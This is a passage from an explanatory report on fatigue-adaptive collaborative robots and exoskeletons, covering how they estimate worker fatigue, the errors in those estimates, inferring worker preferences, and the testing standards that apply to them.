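The sawing robot changes roles all at once. *Arbitration of Authority in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gil Andrés, Beckers and colleagues, 2022) describes a more gradual system for jobs in which a person and a robot press a tool against a surface together. The system considers both posture and fatigue, and varies the robot's share of the force.

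A camera tracks the person's joints, and the software calculates the arm's manipulability, which is how well it can push in the direction the task requires. Manipulability is low when the arm's position makes the joints work hard to produce a modest push. Gil Andrés and colleagues treat help with a weak posture as preventive, because it reduces effort before fatigue builds up. The software also estimates fatigue from electrode signals, using the equations from the sawing experiments, and help in response to this estimate is reactive.

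The software divides each measure into low, medium and high, and sets the robot's share of the force as follows:

| Posture for this push | Low fatigue | Medium fatigue | High fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Strong | 10% | 30% | 90% |

The robot changes gradually between these levels and stays at each one for at least five seconds so that the person can adjust. The system can also use posture alone, which would suit jobs too quick to justify attaching electrodes.

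The researchers tested the system on one person, who pushed down on a table with the robot for about 50 seconds in four arm postures. Together they had to produce a force of 50 newtons. The robot took most of the load when the posture was weak, although the smoothing delayed this by about 13 seconds. It also took more when the fatigue estimate rose. With the arm almost straight, the person supplied most of the force with little muscle activity. The researchers had made the fatigue estimate unusually sensitive to see these changes quickly. The test therefore shows that the software follows its rules, but not whether those rules prevent fatigue over a working day.

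Under these rules, a fresh worker in a weak posture supplies only 5 of the 50 newtons, while one who moves into a strong posture has to supply 45. The extra help is meant to give people a chance to reposition themselves, but they lose most of it when they do. Someone who finds the weak posture comfortable enough with the robot's help might reasonably stay in it.

Gil Andrés and colleagues chose a few fixed levels as a compromise between an all-or-nothing takeover and continuous adjustment. An all-or-nothing takeover makes it clear who is responsible for good or bad work, but the change can be too sudden to adjust to. Continuous adjustment is smoother, but constantly adapting to it takes effort. They also wanted to keep people involved, because a bored person pays less attention and may miss a fault or a danger.

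### More help, less attention

An experiment at Texas A&M University, published in 2021, tested how more help from a robot affects attention. Eight men and eight women, all engineering students, used a joystick to guide a robot as it polished metal along an S-shaped path. At the low level of assistance, they did all the steering and the robot limited its downward force. At the high level, the robot also made the turns, and an on-screen message showed when it was in control. The researchers chose the level for each set of trials, so the robot did not adapt to anyone's fatigue.

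With more assistance, the average distance from the path fell from 0.8 to 0.4 centimetres, and the work went about 6% faster. Participants also reported less effort and slightly less fatigue. But their scores for alertness, concentration and related forms of engagement fell from 11.3 to 10.1. Their overall awareness of the situation may also have fallen a little, though that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089).

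A robot that takes over when someone is tired gives that person a rest, but the person is also supposed to supervise and may be less ready to step in if the robot makes a mistake. The experiment can't show how large this problem would be in heavy work, because moving a joystick takes little strength. The researchers tired the participants mentally with an hour-long memory test before one of the two sessions, but this slowed their polishing by only about 1%.

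Men and women differed in how much they thought the robot had helped. With more assistance, women's average rating of their own performance rose from 14.5 to 16.1, while men's barely changed, from 14.1 to 14.2, even though their work improved about as much. The difference in ratings between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but follow-up comparisons found no clear change within either group. With eight people in each, the study is too small to justify designing different robots for men and women. The result suggests that some people may not notice help that makes their work more accurate, and might turn it down if they had the choice.

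### Changing the pace or reassigning tasks

When a robot and a worker do separate parts of a job, the robot can help by slowing down. *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* mentions an earlier assembly system in which a robot placed parts beside a worker and adjusted its speed according to a model of the worker's muscle fatigue.

A small change of pace can keep the robot from having to take over. In the fatigue equations, the example worker who pulls at 30% activation for one second and then rests for one second eventually reaches the 30% trigger. If the robot stretched each rest to a second and a half, the fatigue estimate would level off at about 29%, below the trigger, but the worker would make 20% fewer pulls per minute.

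Reassigning tasks can relieve a tired worker without slowing the line. Bettoni, Montini and colleagues tested this in a factory that makes plastic products (*Mutualistic and Adaptive Human-Machine Collaboration*, 2020). A moulding press produced a new piece about every 55 seconds, and workers had to finish each one while it was at the right temperature. They often lost track of the order, which led to faulty pieces.

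The researchers divided the job into 13 tasks, some of which either the worker or a cobot could do, and drew up ten ways of sharing them. A chest strap and a wristband recorded heart rate, skin conductance and other signals. Software combined these with personal details, including answers to a questionnaire about musculoskeletal pain, to predict how the worker would rate their exertion from 0 to 10. The average error was 0.7 points. A separate program used heartbeat data to classify the worker as mentally stressed or not. The system then used these estimates, along with how production was going, to suggest a new division of tasks.

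The worker approved or rejected each suggestion on a smartwatch, and could also ask for a change. This is an override, meaning that the worker can refuse, stop or change the machine's help, whereas the sawing robot takes over automatically. But the division of tasks changed every 5.45 minutes on average, which would add up to about 88 approvals in an eight-hour shift. A worker who has to finish a piece every 55 seconds could easily start tapping "approve" without thinking.

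Four workers each did one session without the cobot and one with it. With the cobot, productivity rose by 16%, and the share of pieces with quality problems fell from 4.1% to 0.2%. The workers' own ratings of physical stress fell by 12% and of mental stress by 16.7%. The sensor-based measures improved much less, by 1.45% for physical stress and 6.9% for mental stress. With only four people, the 1.45% change could be due to chance.

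The comparison also can't isolate the effect of adapting to fatigue, because the first session had neither the cobot nor the adaptive software and the second had both. A cobot that followed a fixed schedule might have done just as well. The new workstation also kept the pieces in order and checked every one, however tired the worker was, which could explain much of the improvement in quality. Still, the trial involved real workers on a real production line, and they said the job had become less monotonous.

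The review by Morandini and colleagues covers 23 experiments, including the Bettoni trial, with 331 participants in total. The cobots in these experiments adapted mostly to mental workload and attention. In one, a robot helping to assemble a drill put simpler tasks first when the person seemed overloaded. In another, a surgical robot passed the needle when the surgeon's mental workload was high. Stress and fatigue came up less often, and the usual responses were to slow the robot down or reassign tasks.

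Morandini and colleagues classify fatigue as an emotional state of low energy and reduced mental efficiency. They searched for papers that mentioned psychological, cognitive, emotional or mental states, so they were likely to miss work on tired muscles, and their list does not include the sawing experiments. The review is good evidence that research on psychological states concentrates on mental workload, but it can't show how common adaptation to muscular fatigue is.

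The review reports benefits in 21 of the 23 experiments, including faster work and lower mental load. Most of the experiments were single laboratory sessions, which gave people little time to change their own behaviour in response to the robot. The review points out that researchers have paid little attention to such changes. A worker who noticed that the robot slowed down whenever their heart rate rose might learn to trust it or to work around it.

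### How an exoskeleton sets its support

An active exoskeleton has to set the torque, or turning force, of its motors from moment to moment. One approach is to follow the wearer's movement. For an arm-support device, the software can measure the angle of the arm and cancel part of its weight:

torque = support share × weight of arm × distance from shoulder to the arm's centre of mass × sin(angle)

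The angle is 0° when the arm hangs down and 90° when it points straight ahead. If the arm weighs 34 newtons and its centre of mass is 0.3 metres from the shoulder, gravity produces a torque of about 10 newton-metres at 90°. With a support share of 50%, the device supplies half of that torque. The support at any given angle stays the same all day, however tired the wearer is.

Another approach is to set the motor's torque in proportion to the wearer's muscle activity, measured by EMG. Suppose a task requires 12 newton-metres, and a fresh muscle can produce 40 at full activation. Without help, the muscle works at 30%. If the motor adds 0.2 newton-metres for each percentage point of activation, the muscle settles at 20%, supplying 8 newton-metres while the motor supplies 4. If the muscle then tires until it can produce only 30 newton-metres at full activation, its activity rises to 24% and the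 motor's contribution to 4.8 newton-metres.

Real muscles behave less regularly than this, but the example shows that an EMG-controlled exoskeleton may give a tired person more help without estimating fatigue. Because the controller responds to effort, whatever the cause, it would respond in the same way if the muscle were fresh and the load had increased to 14.4 newton-metres.

If a wearer lifts the same box in the same way at the start and end of a shift, a device that follows movement gives the same support both times. One that follows EMG gives more support at the end only if the muscle is more active at that moment. A fatigue-adaptive device can give more at the end because its fatigue estimate accounts for the earlier work.

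A device can reduce fatigue without measuring it. Gil Andrés and colleagues describe an earlier arm exoskeleton that added force in the directions where the wearer's posture was weak. It reduced effort, and therefore probably fatigue, but it did not monitor how tired the wearer was.

### A squatting support controlled by EMG

*A Semi-active Exoskeleton Based on EMGs Reduces Muscle Fatigue When Squatting* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a leg support, weighing about 2.1 kilograms, for people who have to squat at work. At first glance, it can look as if it adapts to fatigue. A "semi-active" device uses a small motor to adjust a spring or lock instead of moving the wearer's limbs directly.

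The device has a free mode for walking and two modes for squatting. In the rigid mode, the knee joint locks and the wearer can rest on the device like a chair. In the elastic mode, a spring gives way as the wearer squats lower and helps them rise again. Electrodes record activity in the buttock and thigh muscles. When the signals vary a lot, as they do when the wearer keeps changing height, a motor engages the spring. When they are steadier, the motor releases the spring and the device returns to rigid support.

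Although the controller uses EMG, it adjusts to movement rather than fatigue. An exhausted worker who kept still would get the same rigid support as one who had just started. An employer who read that a device was "EMG-controlled" would need to know what the software calculated from the signal before concluding that it responded to fatigue.

Four people tested the device while using an electric drill for two minutes. The amplitude of their muscle signals fell by 36% to 98.5%, depending on the muscle, and the reduction was statistically significant in seven of the eight muscles. The device also took about 64% of the load off their feet in separate squatting tests. Walking with it in free mode used 2.5% to 2.9% more energy.

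The reductions in muscle activity are impressive, but they don't fully support the title's claim about fatigue. The researchers compared muscle activity with and without the device and did not measure how much strength people had lost after a long period of squatting. Less activity probably means less fatigue here, since the legs are carrying less weight, but how much less is unknown.

### Support levels in overhead work

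An experiment on overhead work came closer to measuring fatigue itself. *Evaluation of fatigue progression during overhead tasks* (Zakir, Grazi and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings of ten men who turned a screw above their heads for six minutes at a time. They did this once without an exoskeleton and once at each of three levels of support, with ten minutes of rest in between. The exoskeleton held up their arms with springs, which a small motor could tighten to increase the support.

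The researchers tracked fatigue by the fall in the median frequency of the shoulder muscles' EMG, which is a more reliable sign here than in sawing because the arms stay almost still. With the highest level of support, the fall was 64% smaller at the front of the left shoulder and 37% smaller at the front of the right than without the device. The back of the shoulder, which mainly steadies the joint in this task, benefited less. Heart rate also rose up to about 43% more slowly with the exoskeleton.

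Wearing the device mattered more than its support level, which had a less clear effect. The highest level reduced signs of fatigue at the front of both shoulders more than the lowest did, but heart rate did not differ significantly between the three levels.

The three levels were also close together, cancelling roughly 46%, 52% and 56% of the arm's weight. A controller that switched between them as the wearer tired could therefore help only a little, and using the highest level from the start might reduce fatigue more. But stronger support requires a tighter spring, which pushes back harder when the wearer lowers their arms. Adapting to fatigue would make most sense in a device with a wider range of support, for work that alternates between holding the arms up and bringing them down.

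None of the settings changed in response to the men's fatigue during the experiment. In June 2025, Zakir and colleagues suggested that researchers could next develop software that adjusts an exoskeleton's support to fatigue in real time.

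## How can a machine misread what a worker needs or wants?

Suppose a worker's heart rate climbs during the last hour of a shift, and a cobot responds by taking over the lifting. This is the right response only if physical effort raised the heart rate and tired the muscles that do the lifting. The worker also has to need a robot's help, rather than a break or a lower shelf, and has to want it. The help should also be good for them in the long run.

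Better sensors can only fix mistakes about the body. Judging whether the worker wants help is a problem of preference inference, which means working out what a person wants from signals or behaviour instead of from an explicit choice. Most fatigue-adaptive prototypes have no separate step for this. They adjust the machine directly from a fatigue estimate, as if all equally tired workers wanted the same thing.

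### Signals with other causes

Medication can hide the rise in heart rate that lifting would normally cause, and heat or anxiety can raise heart rate without any lifting. Beta-blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure, slow the heart, so someone who takes them could be straining hard while a wristband shows a moderate reading. Researchers can avoid this problem by excluding people who take such drugs, but a factory can't choose its workers that way. Wagenblast, Läubli and colleagues (2023), in *Wrist Extensor Muscle Fatigue During a Dual Task*, excluded people taking beta-blockers, painkillers, antidepressants or anti-anxiety drugs, among others.

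Comparing a worker's readings with their own resting level helps if a cause other than fatigue is constant, like a daily pill, but not if it changes during the shift, for instance when someone opens a furnace door or a supervisor comes over to watch.

Wagenblast and colleagues also tested whether mental work adds to muscle fatigue. They had 24 younger people (average age 23) and 24 older people (average age 60) press against a force sensor with one wrist for 30 minutes, at an average of 5% or 10% of their maximum force, while they did an easy or a difficult memory task. Neither the difficulty of the memory task nor age had a detectable effect on how much strength they lost. So if concentration raises a worker's heart rate, a machine that responds with more lifting help may be reacting to muscle fatigue that isn't there. The loads were light and the participants were healthy, so heavier work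 might give a different result.

Age did affect how the work felt. At the lighter load, the older group rated their muscular effort at 5.4 out of 10 and the younger group at 3.6, even though strength did not fall. Software trained on such ratings would tend to estimate higher fatigue for older workers. That might be right if the aim is comfort, but it would be wrong if the aim is to detect a loss of strength.

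EMG is affected by fewer outside factors than heart rate is, but it depends on where the electrodes sit and what lies beneath them. Kiki and colleagues shaved their participants' skin, cleaned it with alcohol and applied conductive gel. The participants were young and fairly lean, with an average body fat of 15%. Fat under the skin weakens the signal, so the same effort can produce a smaller reading in someone with more fat. Scaling each reading against the person's maximum contraction largely corrects for this if the electrode stays where it was during calibration. If it slips and loses a quarter of the signal, a muscle working at 12% of its maximum will appear to be working at 9%. The fatigue equations behind the sawing arm would then count that work as rest, because they treat any activity below 10% as recovery.

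### Errors around the trigger level

Even a clean signal may not track fatigue closely. Marina, Torrado and Bescós (2021), in *Recovery and Fatigue Behavior of Forearm Muscles*, had 21 motorcycle racers repeat a braking grip until their maximum grip strength had fallen by 53%. They note that studies of stop-start tasks like this regularly find a loss of strength but do not consistently find the expected fall in EMG frequency.

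The size of the error matters most near the trigger level, because that is where it changes what the machine does. The best model from Kiki and colleagues had a typical error of 20.8 points on a scale from 0 (fresh) to 100 (unable to continue). They did not connect it to a robot's behaviour, so suppose that a robot steps in whenever the estimate reaches 30. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and are as likely to be too high as too low. Then:

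- For a person whose true level is 60, the chance that the robot fails to step in is Φ((30 − 60) / 20.8) = Φ(−1.44), or about 7%.
- For a person whose true level is 10, the chance that it steps in anyway is 1 − Φ((30 − 10) / 20.8) = 1 − Φ(0.96), or about 17%.

Here Φ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre.

With a false alarm rate of 17%, the share of a robot's interventions that are mistaken depends on how often people are fresh. If the robot makes 100 checks, 80 on fresh people at 10 and 20 on tired people at 60, it will step in about 32 times. In about 13 of those cases, or 42%, the person will be fresh. Raising the trigger to 40 reverses the two error rates, so that the robot misses 17% of the tired people and steps in for 7% of the fresh ones, which means that whoever sets the trigger is deciding which mistake matters more.

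The error also varied between people, from 12 to 26 points, so the same trigger would serve some workers much better than others:

| Typical error for this person | Robot fails to step in at 60 | Robot steps in at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 1% | 5% |
| 20.8 points | 7% | 17% |
| 26 points | 12% | 22% |

Averaging four readings with independent errors would halve the 20.8-point error and cut the false alarm rate for a person at 10 from 17% to about 3%. But a displaced electrode distorts all four readings in the same way, so averaging doesn't reduce that error.

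Real errors are also unlikely to be spread so evenly. When a signal is weak, models that minimise squared error tend to give estimates too close to the middle of the scale. This would raise the scores of people who are not tired and could make false alarms more common than calculated.

### Low effort counted as rest

The 10% cut-off in the sawing arm's equations causes a different kind of mistake, even with perfect electrodes. For the example worker from earlier, who can hold 20% activation for 300 seconds, the fatigue estimate reaches 0.99 after ten minutes of steady work at 10.1% activation but stays at zero all day at 9.9%. Muscle fatigue doesn't change that abruptly with activation, and ordinary noise in an EMG signal is larger than the difference between those two levels.

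This can matter during long, light contractions. In *The effect of sustained low-intensity contractions on supraspinal fatigue*, Søgaard, Gandevia and colleagues (2006) had nine people bend an elbow against a steady load for 43 minutes at 15% of their maximum force. The electrical activity of the biceps started at 6.9% of its maximum, below the cut-off. By the end, it had risen to 20%, elbow strength had fallen to 59% of its starting value, and the participants' ratings of effort had risen from 2 to 8 out of 10.

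In this case, the equations would eventually have detected the fatigue, because the muscle's electrical activity rose as the muscle tired. If the activity rose at a steady rate, it would have passed 10% after about ten minutes. With the example worker's fatigue capacity, the estimate would then have gone from zero to the 30% trigger in about 43 seconds. A robot using these equations would have missed the first ten minutes of fatigue and then responded as if the fatigue had come on suddenly.

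It is less clear whether work below the cut-off is tiring. In the wrist experiment by Wagenblast and colleagues, maximum force fell from about 138 to 123 newtons at the 10% load but did not fall at the 5% load, which gives some support for a cut-off. But EMG showed small signs of fatigue at both loads. A review, *Assessment of muscle activity using electrical stimulation and mechanomyography*, also describes a study in which a 30-minute handgrip at 5% of maximum caused low-frequency fatigue that lasted two hours. A muscle with low-frequency fatigue responds less to the slow trains of nerve pulses that drive everyday effort, and a test of maximum strength can easily miss this.

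Force and EMG percentages are not interchangeable. In the elbow experiment, a 15% load corresponded to 6.9% electrical activity. In the wrist experiment, the forearm muscles were mostly above 10% activity during the periods that the researchers analysed. Neither experiment therefore tested exactly what the equations assume. A better model could let effort and recovery happen at the same time, which would remove the sudden jump at 10%, but someone would still have to measure how quickly light work tires each muscle.

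### Assistance that lowers the signal

When a robot or exoskeleton takes some of the load, the muscle does less and its EMG signal falls. In *Relationship Between Muscular Activity and Assistance Magnitude*, researchers tested a soft exosuit controlled by EMG and found that more assistance reduced muscle activity and delayed fatigue. This is what a support device should do, but it means a low reading can show either that the job has become easier or that the device is working. Software that can't tell the difference may withdraw the help too soon.

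Suppose that holding a tool takes 12 newton-metres of torque and that the worker's muscle can produce 40 at full activation. An exoskeleton supplies 6 newton-metres, so the muscle works at 15%. If the software halves its help whenever activation is below 20%, the help drops to 3 newton-metres and activation rises to 22.5%. If it restores full help above 20%, activation falls back to 15% and the cycle starts again, even though the tool's weight hasn't changed.

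One solution is to add the motor's contribution back. The software can estimate that the muscle is supplying 6 newton-metres, add the motor's 6, and conclude that the job still takes 12. This works only if the software converts EMG into torque correctly, and fatigue changes the conversion. In *Corticospinal, reticulospinal and motoneuronal contributions to fatigability during a sustained contraction*, people kept the EMG of their elbow muscles at 40% of maximum for five minutes, but their force fell from 167 to 76 newtons. By the end, software that still used the initial conversion would have estimated more than twice the muscle's actual force.

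The sawing arm has a similar problem. After it took over, the men's shoulder activity averaged 6%, which the equations treated as complete rest. That is close to the biceps' activity at the start of the 43-minute hold. The comparison isn't exact, because sawing lets the muscle relax between efforts and a steady hold does not. But a robot that relied on this estimate of rest could return work to a muscle that had hardly stopped working.

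In the equations, recovery is also fast and complete. With the example worker's values, the fatigue estimate falls from 1 to 0.01 in just under two minutes. But during the recovery period that Søgaard and colleagues measured after the elbow hold, strength returned to only 85% of its starting level, and the muscle's response to a single electrical pulse did not recover at all.

Recovery can also slow over the day. In the simulated construction task by Wang and colleagues, 16 people worked for an hour, rested for half an hour, and then did both again. Their ratings of physical strain fell more slowly in the second rest than in the first. A robot set to use the same recovery rate all day would probably return the load in the afternoon before the worker had recovered.

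### Tiredness and the need for help

Even a correct fatigue estimate doesn't show what would help the worker. A tired worker with one box left may need nothing, while someone who has just arrived with a sore shoulder may need help starting with the first lift. Others may need a break, a different task or a colleague's help.

A robot's help can also add to the kind of tiredness that the sensors don't measure. Wang and colleagues had each participant build wooden wall panels once by hand and once with a robot arm that placed some of the timber and drove some of the screws. The robot followed a fixed program and did not respond to fatigue. Participants also did mental arithmetic while they worked and paused building to inspect patterns on a screen.

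Ratings of mental effort rose faster with the robot, even though it was meant to relieve people. The difference was small, about 4 extra points on a 150-point scale after an hour. The effect on physical strain is unknown because the statistical models could not produce a stable estimate, partly due to large differences between people. If a robot like this had stepped in because its user was tired from concentrating, it might have made that tiredness worse.

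The same amount of support can also help some workers more than others. A spring that supplies 5 newton-metres provides half the support for an arm that needs 10 to hold it up, but only a little over a third for one that needs 14. Zakir and colleagues suggest that differences in body size may explain why their three levels of exoskeleton support had less distinct effects than they expected. Increasing support by one level would therefore help a large worker less than a small one, even if both were equally tired.

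### Needing help and asking for it

Letting workers ask for help would be simpler, but people often put off asking. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025) had 20 people build a 32-piece model with a cobot that fetched parts on command. The researchers hid one piece in a cardboard box and removed the colours from the tablet instructions so that everyone would get stuck. Participants could say "need help" at any time to reach an assistant.

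People waited an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after they seemed to realise they needed it. Four waited more than three minutes, and two never asked. About 70% showed clear frustration or stress while they were stuck, and two stared at the robot. Two people failed to finish the model, and another two finished it without the missing piece.

The assistant in the study was a person in another room, though the title could suggest it was a robot. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants mentioned a fear of bothering the assistant and 7 a fear of being judged. All 20 said they would feel comfortable asking a robot for help, while 8 said the same about a person. Nobody received help from a robot, so the answers about robots are predictions. The participants were also stuck on a puzzle, not tired, and admitting tiredness at work may feel riskier than admitting that a puzzle piece is missing.

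The delay is a good reason for a robot to offer help without waiting for a request. Eleven participants liked that idea, and eleven liked the idea of asking the robot themselves. But nine were concerned about a robot that stepped in too soon, and five about one that helped continuously. One participant said an expert would not like a robot to help "very soon". Seven wanted hints instead of complete solutions, and one suggestion was for the robot to point to the missing piece instead of bringing it.

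A robot would also struggle to recognise the right moment to help. The researchers watched the videos and judged that people showed signs of needing help for about 7.5 minutes on average. For 5.2 of those minutes, people only paused or looked around, which could equally mean they were thinking. A robot that responded to every pause would interrupt people who were about to solve the problem themselves, but waiting for clearer signs would leave others stuck for longer.

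### Settings that wearers choose

In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) let people choose how much help they got from a pair of powered ankle exoskeletons by adjusting them while walking. The researchers studied whether people chose similar settings when they repeated the process, and how their preferences changed with walking speed and time in the device. The exoskeletons did not estimate fatigue.

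According to Robohub's *exoskeletons with personalize your own settings*, users' height and weight did not affect the settings they preferred, although experts commonly use both to tune exoskeletons and robotic prostheses. Personal details may therefore be a poor way to predict a worker's preferences.

People can also compare settings instead of adjusting a dial. *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes a system that offers two patterns of assistance. The wearer chooses one, and the system presents another to compare with it. Comparing is easier for someone who can feel which setting is better but couldn't say why. It takes time, however. Finding the best of 16 settings by knockout would take 15 comparisons, so the system uses earlier data to pick the pairs. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop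 tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work.

An exoskeleton can also let the wearer choose through muscle activity. In *Learning to walk with an adaptive gain proportional myoelectric controller*, Koller, Jacobs and colleagues (2015) tested eight people in ankle exoskeletons that turned electrical signals from their muscles (EMG) into motor power. The software kept adjusting the gain, the amount of power for a given signal, to suit the wearer's muscle activity. The researchers expected people to save energy because they could in effect settle on the gain they preferred. This method needs no dial or screen, but it makes a preference harder to tell from a habit. For example, someone may tense their calf because the device feels unfamiliar, rather than because they want a different gain.

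People may not choose the setting that is best for their muscles. In *A passive upper limb exoskeleton effectively reduces shoulder muscle activity*, the highest support level made the work feel less physically demanding, but people found it the least comfortable. A machine that aimed for the lowest effort would have picked that setting. *Active exoskeleton reduces erector spinae muscle activity during lifting* likewise warns that the level that most reduces back-muscle activity may not be the one people would use at work. That study did not record comfort, so its warning is a reasonable caution rather than a finding.

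When the ankle exoskeleton preference study came out, the settings people preferred had not yet been compared with the most efficient ones. A University of Michigan (2022) news report lists the effect of people's preferences on their energy use and muscle activity among the questions to answer next. The preferred setting may or may not have been the most efficient one.

### Learning from a push

A cobot can also learn what people want when they push it. A simple controller gives way and then returns to its plan, while a more advanced one treats the push as a correction and changes the plan. The sawing arm copies the person's stroke, but this method tries to learn the person's goal so that the robot can apply it in new situations.

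Suppose a robot carries one end of a panel. Its software gives every possible path a cost, such as:

cost = w₁ × average height + w₂ × length of path

The robot takes the path with the lowest cost. The weights w₁ and w₂ represent how much the person is supposed to dislike a high panel and a long route. If the worker pushes the panel down, the software compares the corrected path with the planned one and updates each weight:

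new weight = old weight − learning rate × (corrected value − planned value)

If the push lowers the panel by 0.2 metres and the learning rate is 5, then w₁ rises by 1. The robot then penalises high paths more and will carry the next panel lower without another push. A worker who really does prefer low panels can correct the robot quickly and naturally this way, without using a menu.

The software can misread a push when its formula leaves out the real reason for it. Perhaps the worker's shoulder is tired and they want the robot to take more of the weight, or a lamp is shining in their eyes. The formula contains only height and length, so the software records a preference for low panels.

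More evidence can make this mistake worse. Some systems assign a probability to each possible explanation and update it after every push. Suppose the software includes only two explanations, that the person prefers low panels or that they don't, and starts with even odds. If a downward push is four times as likely from someone who prefers low panels, one push raises the probability of that explanation to 80%. Three pushes raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of over 98%. The software now gives a false explanation near certainty because the true one was never an option. The next morning, when the worker is rested and wants the panel at eye level, it will take three upward pushes to get back to even odds.

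The software can partly address this by checking how well its best explanation fits a push, and learning less from the push when the fit is poor. If a worker pushed the robot sideways to let a colleague pass, neither height nor length would explain the push, and the software could ignore it once the colleague had gone. This doesn't help with the tired shoulder, because "prefers low panels" fits those pushes perfectly. The designer would have to include fatigue as a possible reason, or the robot would have to ask the worker.

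A worker's failure to correct a robot is also ambiguous. Pushing a robot arm takes effort, especially if the arm has high damping, and a tired person has less effort to spare. If the software treats the absence of a push as approval, its confidence in its plan may be highest just when the worker has given up correcting it.

### Long-term interests

A robot that gave people exactly what they wanted at each moment could still leave them worse off. Someone who turns down the support on an arm exoskeleton because it pinches may put more strain on their shoulder for years. Workers who always accept help may lose practice at part of the job. Some participants in the puzzle study worried that continuous help would limit their ability to work independently, though the experiment was too short to test this.

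Software has little data from which to learn what a worker needs or wants. To estimate fatigue, researchers can compare a sensor reading with a strength test or a rating taken a few seconds later. But an injury can take years to develop, and by then the worker may have changed jobs and the employer may have replaced the machine. A preference recorded on the first day may not last either. The researchers who tested the active back exoskeleton note that their participants had little or no experience with such devices and might have used it differently with practice.

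Better injury data would not be enough to determine a worker's long-term interest, which depends partly on what the worker values. A worker might accept a sore shoulder today to finish early and collect a child from school, and would be the best judge of whether that was worth it. A machine that predicted the injury risk correctly and then forced the worker to slow down could still be wrong about what was best for that worker. Telling the worker about the risk would respect their judgment, provided the estimate was reliable enough to be useful.

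### When to ask and when to infer

Inference is better when decisions come too fast for people to make. An ankle exoskeleton has to time its push within each step, and no one could press a button every time. Inference also suits people whose hands are full and those who would struggle for two minutes before asking for help. Constant questions, like the frequent approvals in the plastics factory, burden workers too.

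Asking the worker is better when the answer depends on something the sensors can't measure, such as comfort, or when it stays the same for hours. A worker could set the height of a panel or an exoskeleton's maximum support at the start of a shift and change it when necessary. Asking may sometimes be the better way to detect fatigue, too. During the 43-minute elbow hold, ratings of effort rose from 2 to 8 out of 10, while the sawing arm's equations would at first have treated the muscle as resting. Asking for a rating every few minutes could have revealed this increase.

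The choice also depends on how long a wrong guess takes to undo. In the earlier example, 42% of the robot's interventions were for people who were still fresh. Suppose a worker needs 20 seconds to undo an unwanted takeover and 3 seconds to answer a question. Stepping in without asking wastes an average of 8.4 seconds per intervention, so the robot should ask. If undoing the takeover takes only 5 seconds, the average falls to 2.1 seconds, and it makes more sense to step in and let the worker cancel. These figures leave out tired people who don't want help, so the case for asking is stronger than this calculation shows.

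A machine can use the fatigue estimate to decide when to offer help and let the worker decide whether to accept. Participants in the puzzle study suggested something similar, a light to show that the robot was ready to assist while it carried on working. This would make it easier to ask for help without forcing it on anyone. The designer still has to decide what happens if the worker doesn't respond. A robot holding a heavy part should keep holding it, since letting go could hurt someone. One offering to take over a saw should probably leave the worker in charge, because an unexpected change of control could be more dangerous than a few more strokes by a tired worker.

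## How are these systems tested, and what do the tests leave out?

Tests of a fatigue-adaptive machine can address four separate questions, and a good result on one of them leaves the others open:

| Question | Usual method | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is contact with the machine safe? | Risk assessment and measurement of contact forces | Whether the machine helps at the right time |
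| Is the fatigue estimate accurate? | Comparison with a strength test or the person's own rating | Whether the help does any good |
| Does adaptation reduce strain? | Muscle activity and strength loss, with adaptive help and with help that doesn't adapt | Whether less strain now means fewer injuries later |
| Does it reduce injury over years? | Medical records of workers with and without the machine | Which feature of the machine made the difference |

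Robot standards deal mostly with the first question. Most exoskeleton studies deal with strain, but they usually test devices that don't adapt to fatigue.

### Contact with a robot

In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for installed industrial robots (ISO, 2025). The new edition includes most of the requirements from an earlier document on collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, but drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO reasons that only a whole application can be collaborative, which includes the robot, its tool, workpiece, program and task. The saw may be the greatest danger in the sawing arm's application, for example, and a robot carrying a hot metal bolt poses a different risk from one carrying a box of tissues.

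The standard covers three ways to protect people who share a space with a robot. In hand-guided control, the worker steers the robot directly. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops as someone approaches. Power and force limiting keeps the force of any contact low. An annex gives limits for brief bumps, from which the person can pull away, and for longer squeezes, in which the robot traps part of the body. Another annex explains how to check a force-limited application. ISO labels both annexes "informative", meaning they offer guidance rather than set requirements.

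These checks are harder when a machine adapts to fatigue, because its behaviour changes during the job. If the sawing arm trapped someone's hand 5 centimetres short of its target, it would push with about 4 newtons at its lowest stiffness and 75 newtons at its highest. A contact test done only at the lowest stiffness would miss the more dangerous condition. Testers need to check every behaviour that the fatigue estimate can trigger, as well as the transitions between them.

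None of the headings in ISO 10218-2 mentions fatigue, muscle signals or heart rate, but its general rules could still apply. For example, if a company relied on the fatigue estimate to keep workers safe, the software might count as a safety function, and ISO sets performance requirements for those. These requirements mainly concern how reliably a control system carries out its function, so software could meet them and still consistently misjudge a worker's fatigue.

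According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the American version of the standard has a third part for companies that use robots. It covers safe operation and risk assessment, which is useful because an employer may change the task after the installer has left.

### Standards for exoskeletons

ASTM International, another standards organisation, has published the *Standard Test Method for Assessing the Effect of Back Exoskeletons* (2025), a way to measure how much a passive or active device relieves the lower back. The tester calculates the torque a task requires at the worker's lower back and how much of it the exoskeleton supplies. If a lift requires 150 newton-metres and the device supplies 30, the worker's back has to supply 120, or 20% less. The tester then estimates how the risk of back disorders changes. This estimate can help an employer decide which jobs suit a device,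 but it is not based on a count of injured workers. The method does not cover overhead work or risks that come mainly from twisting.

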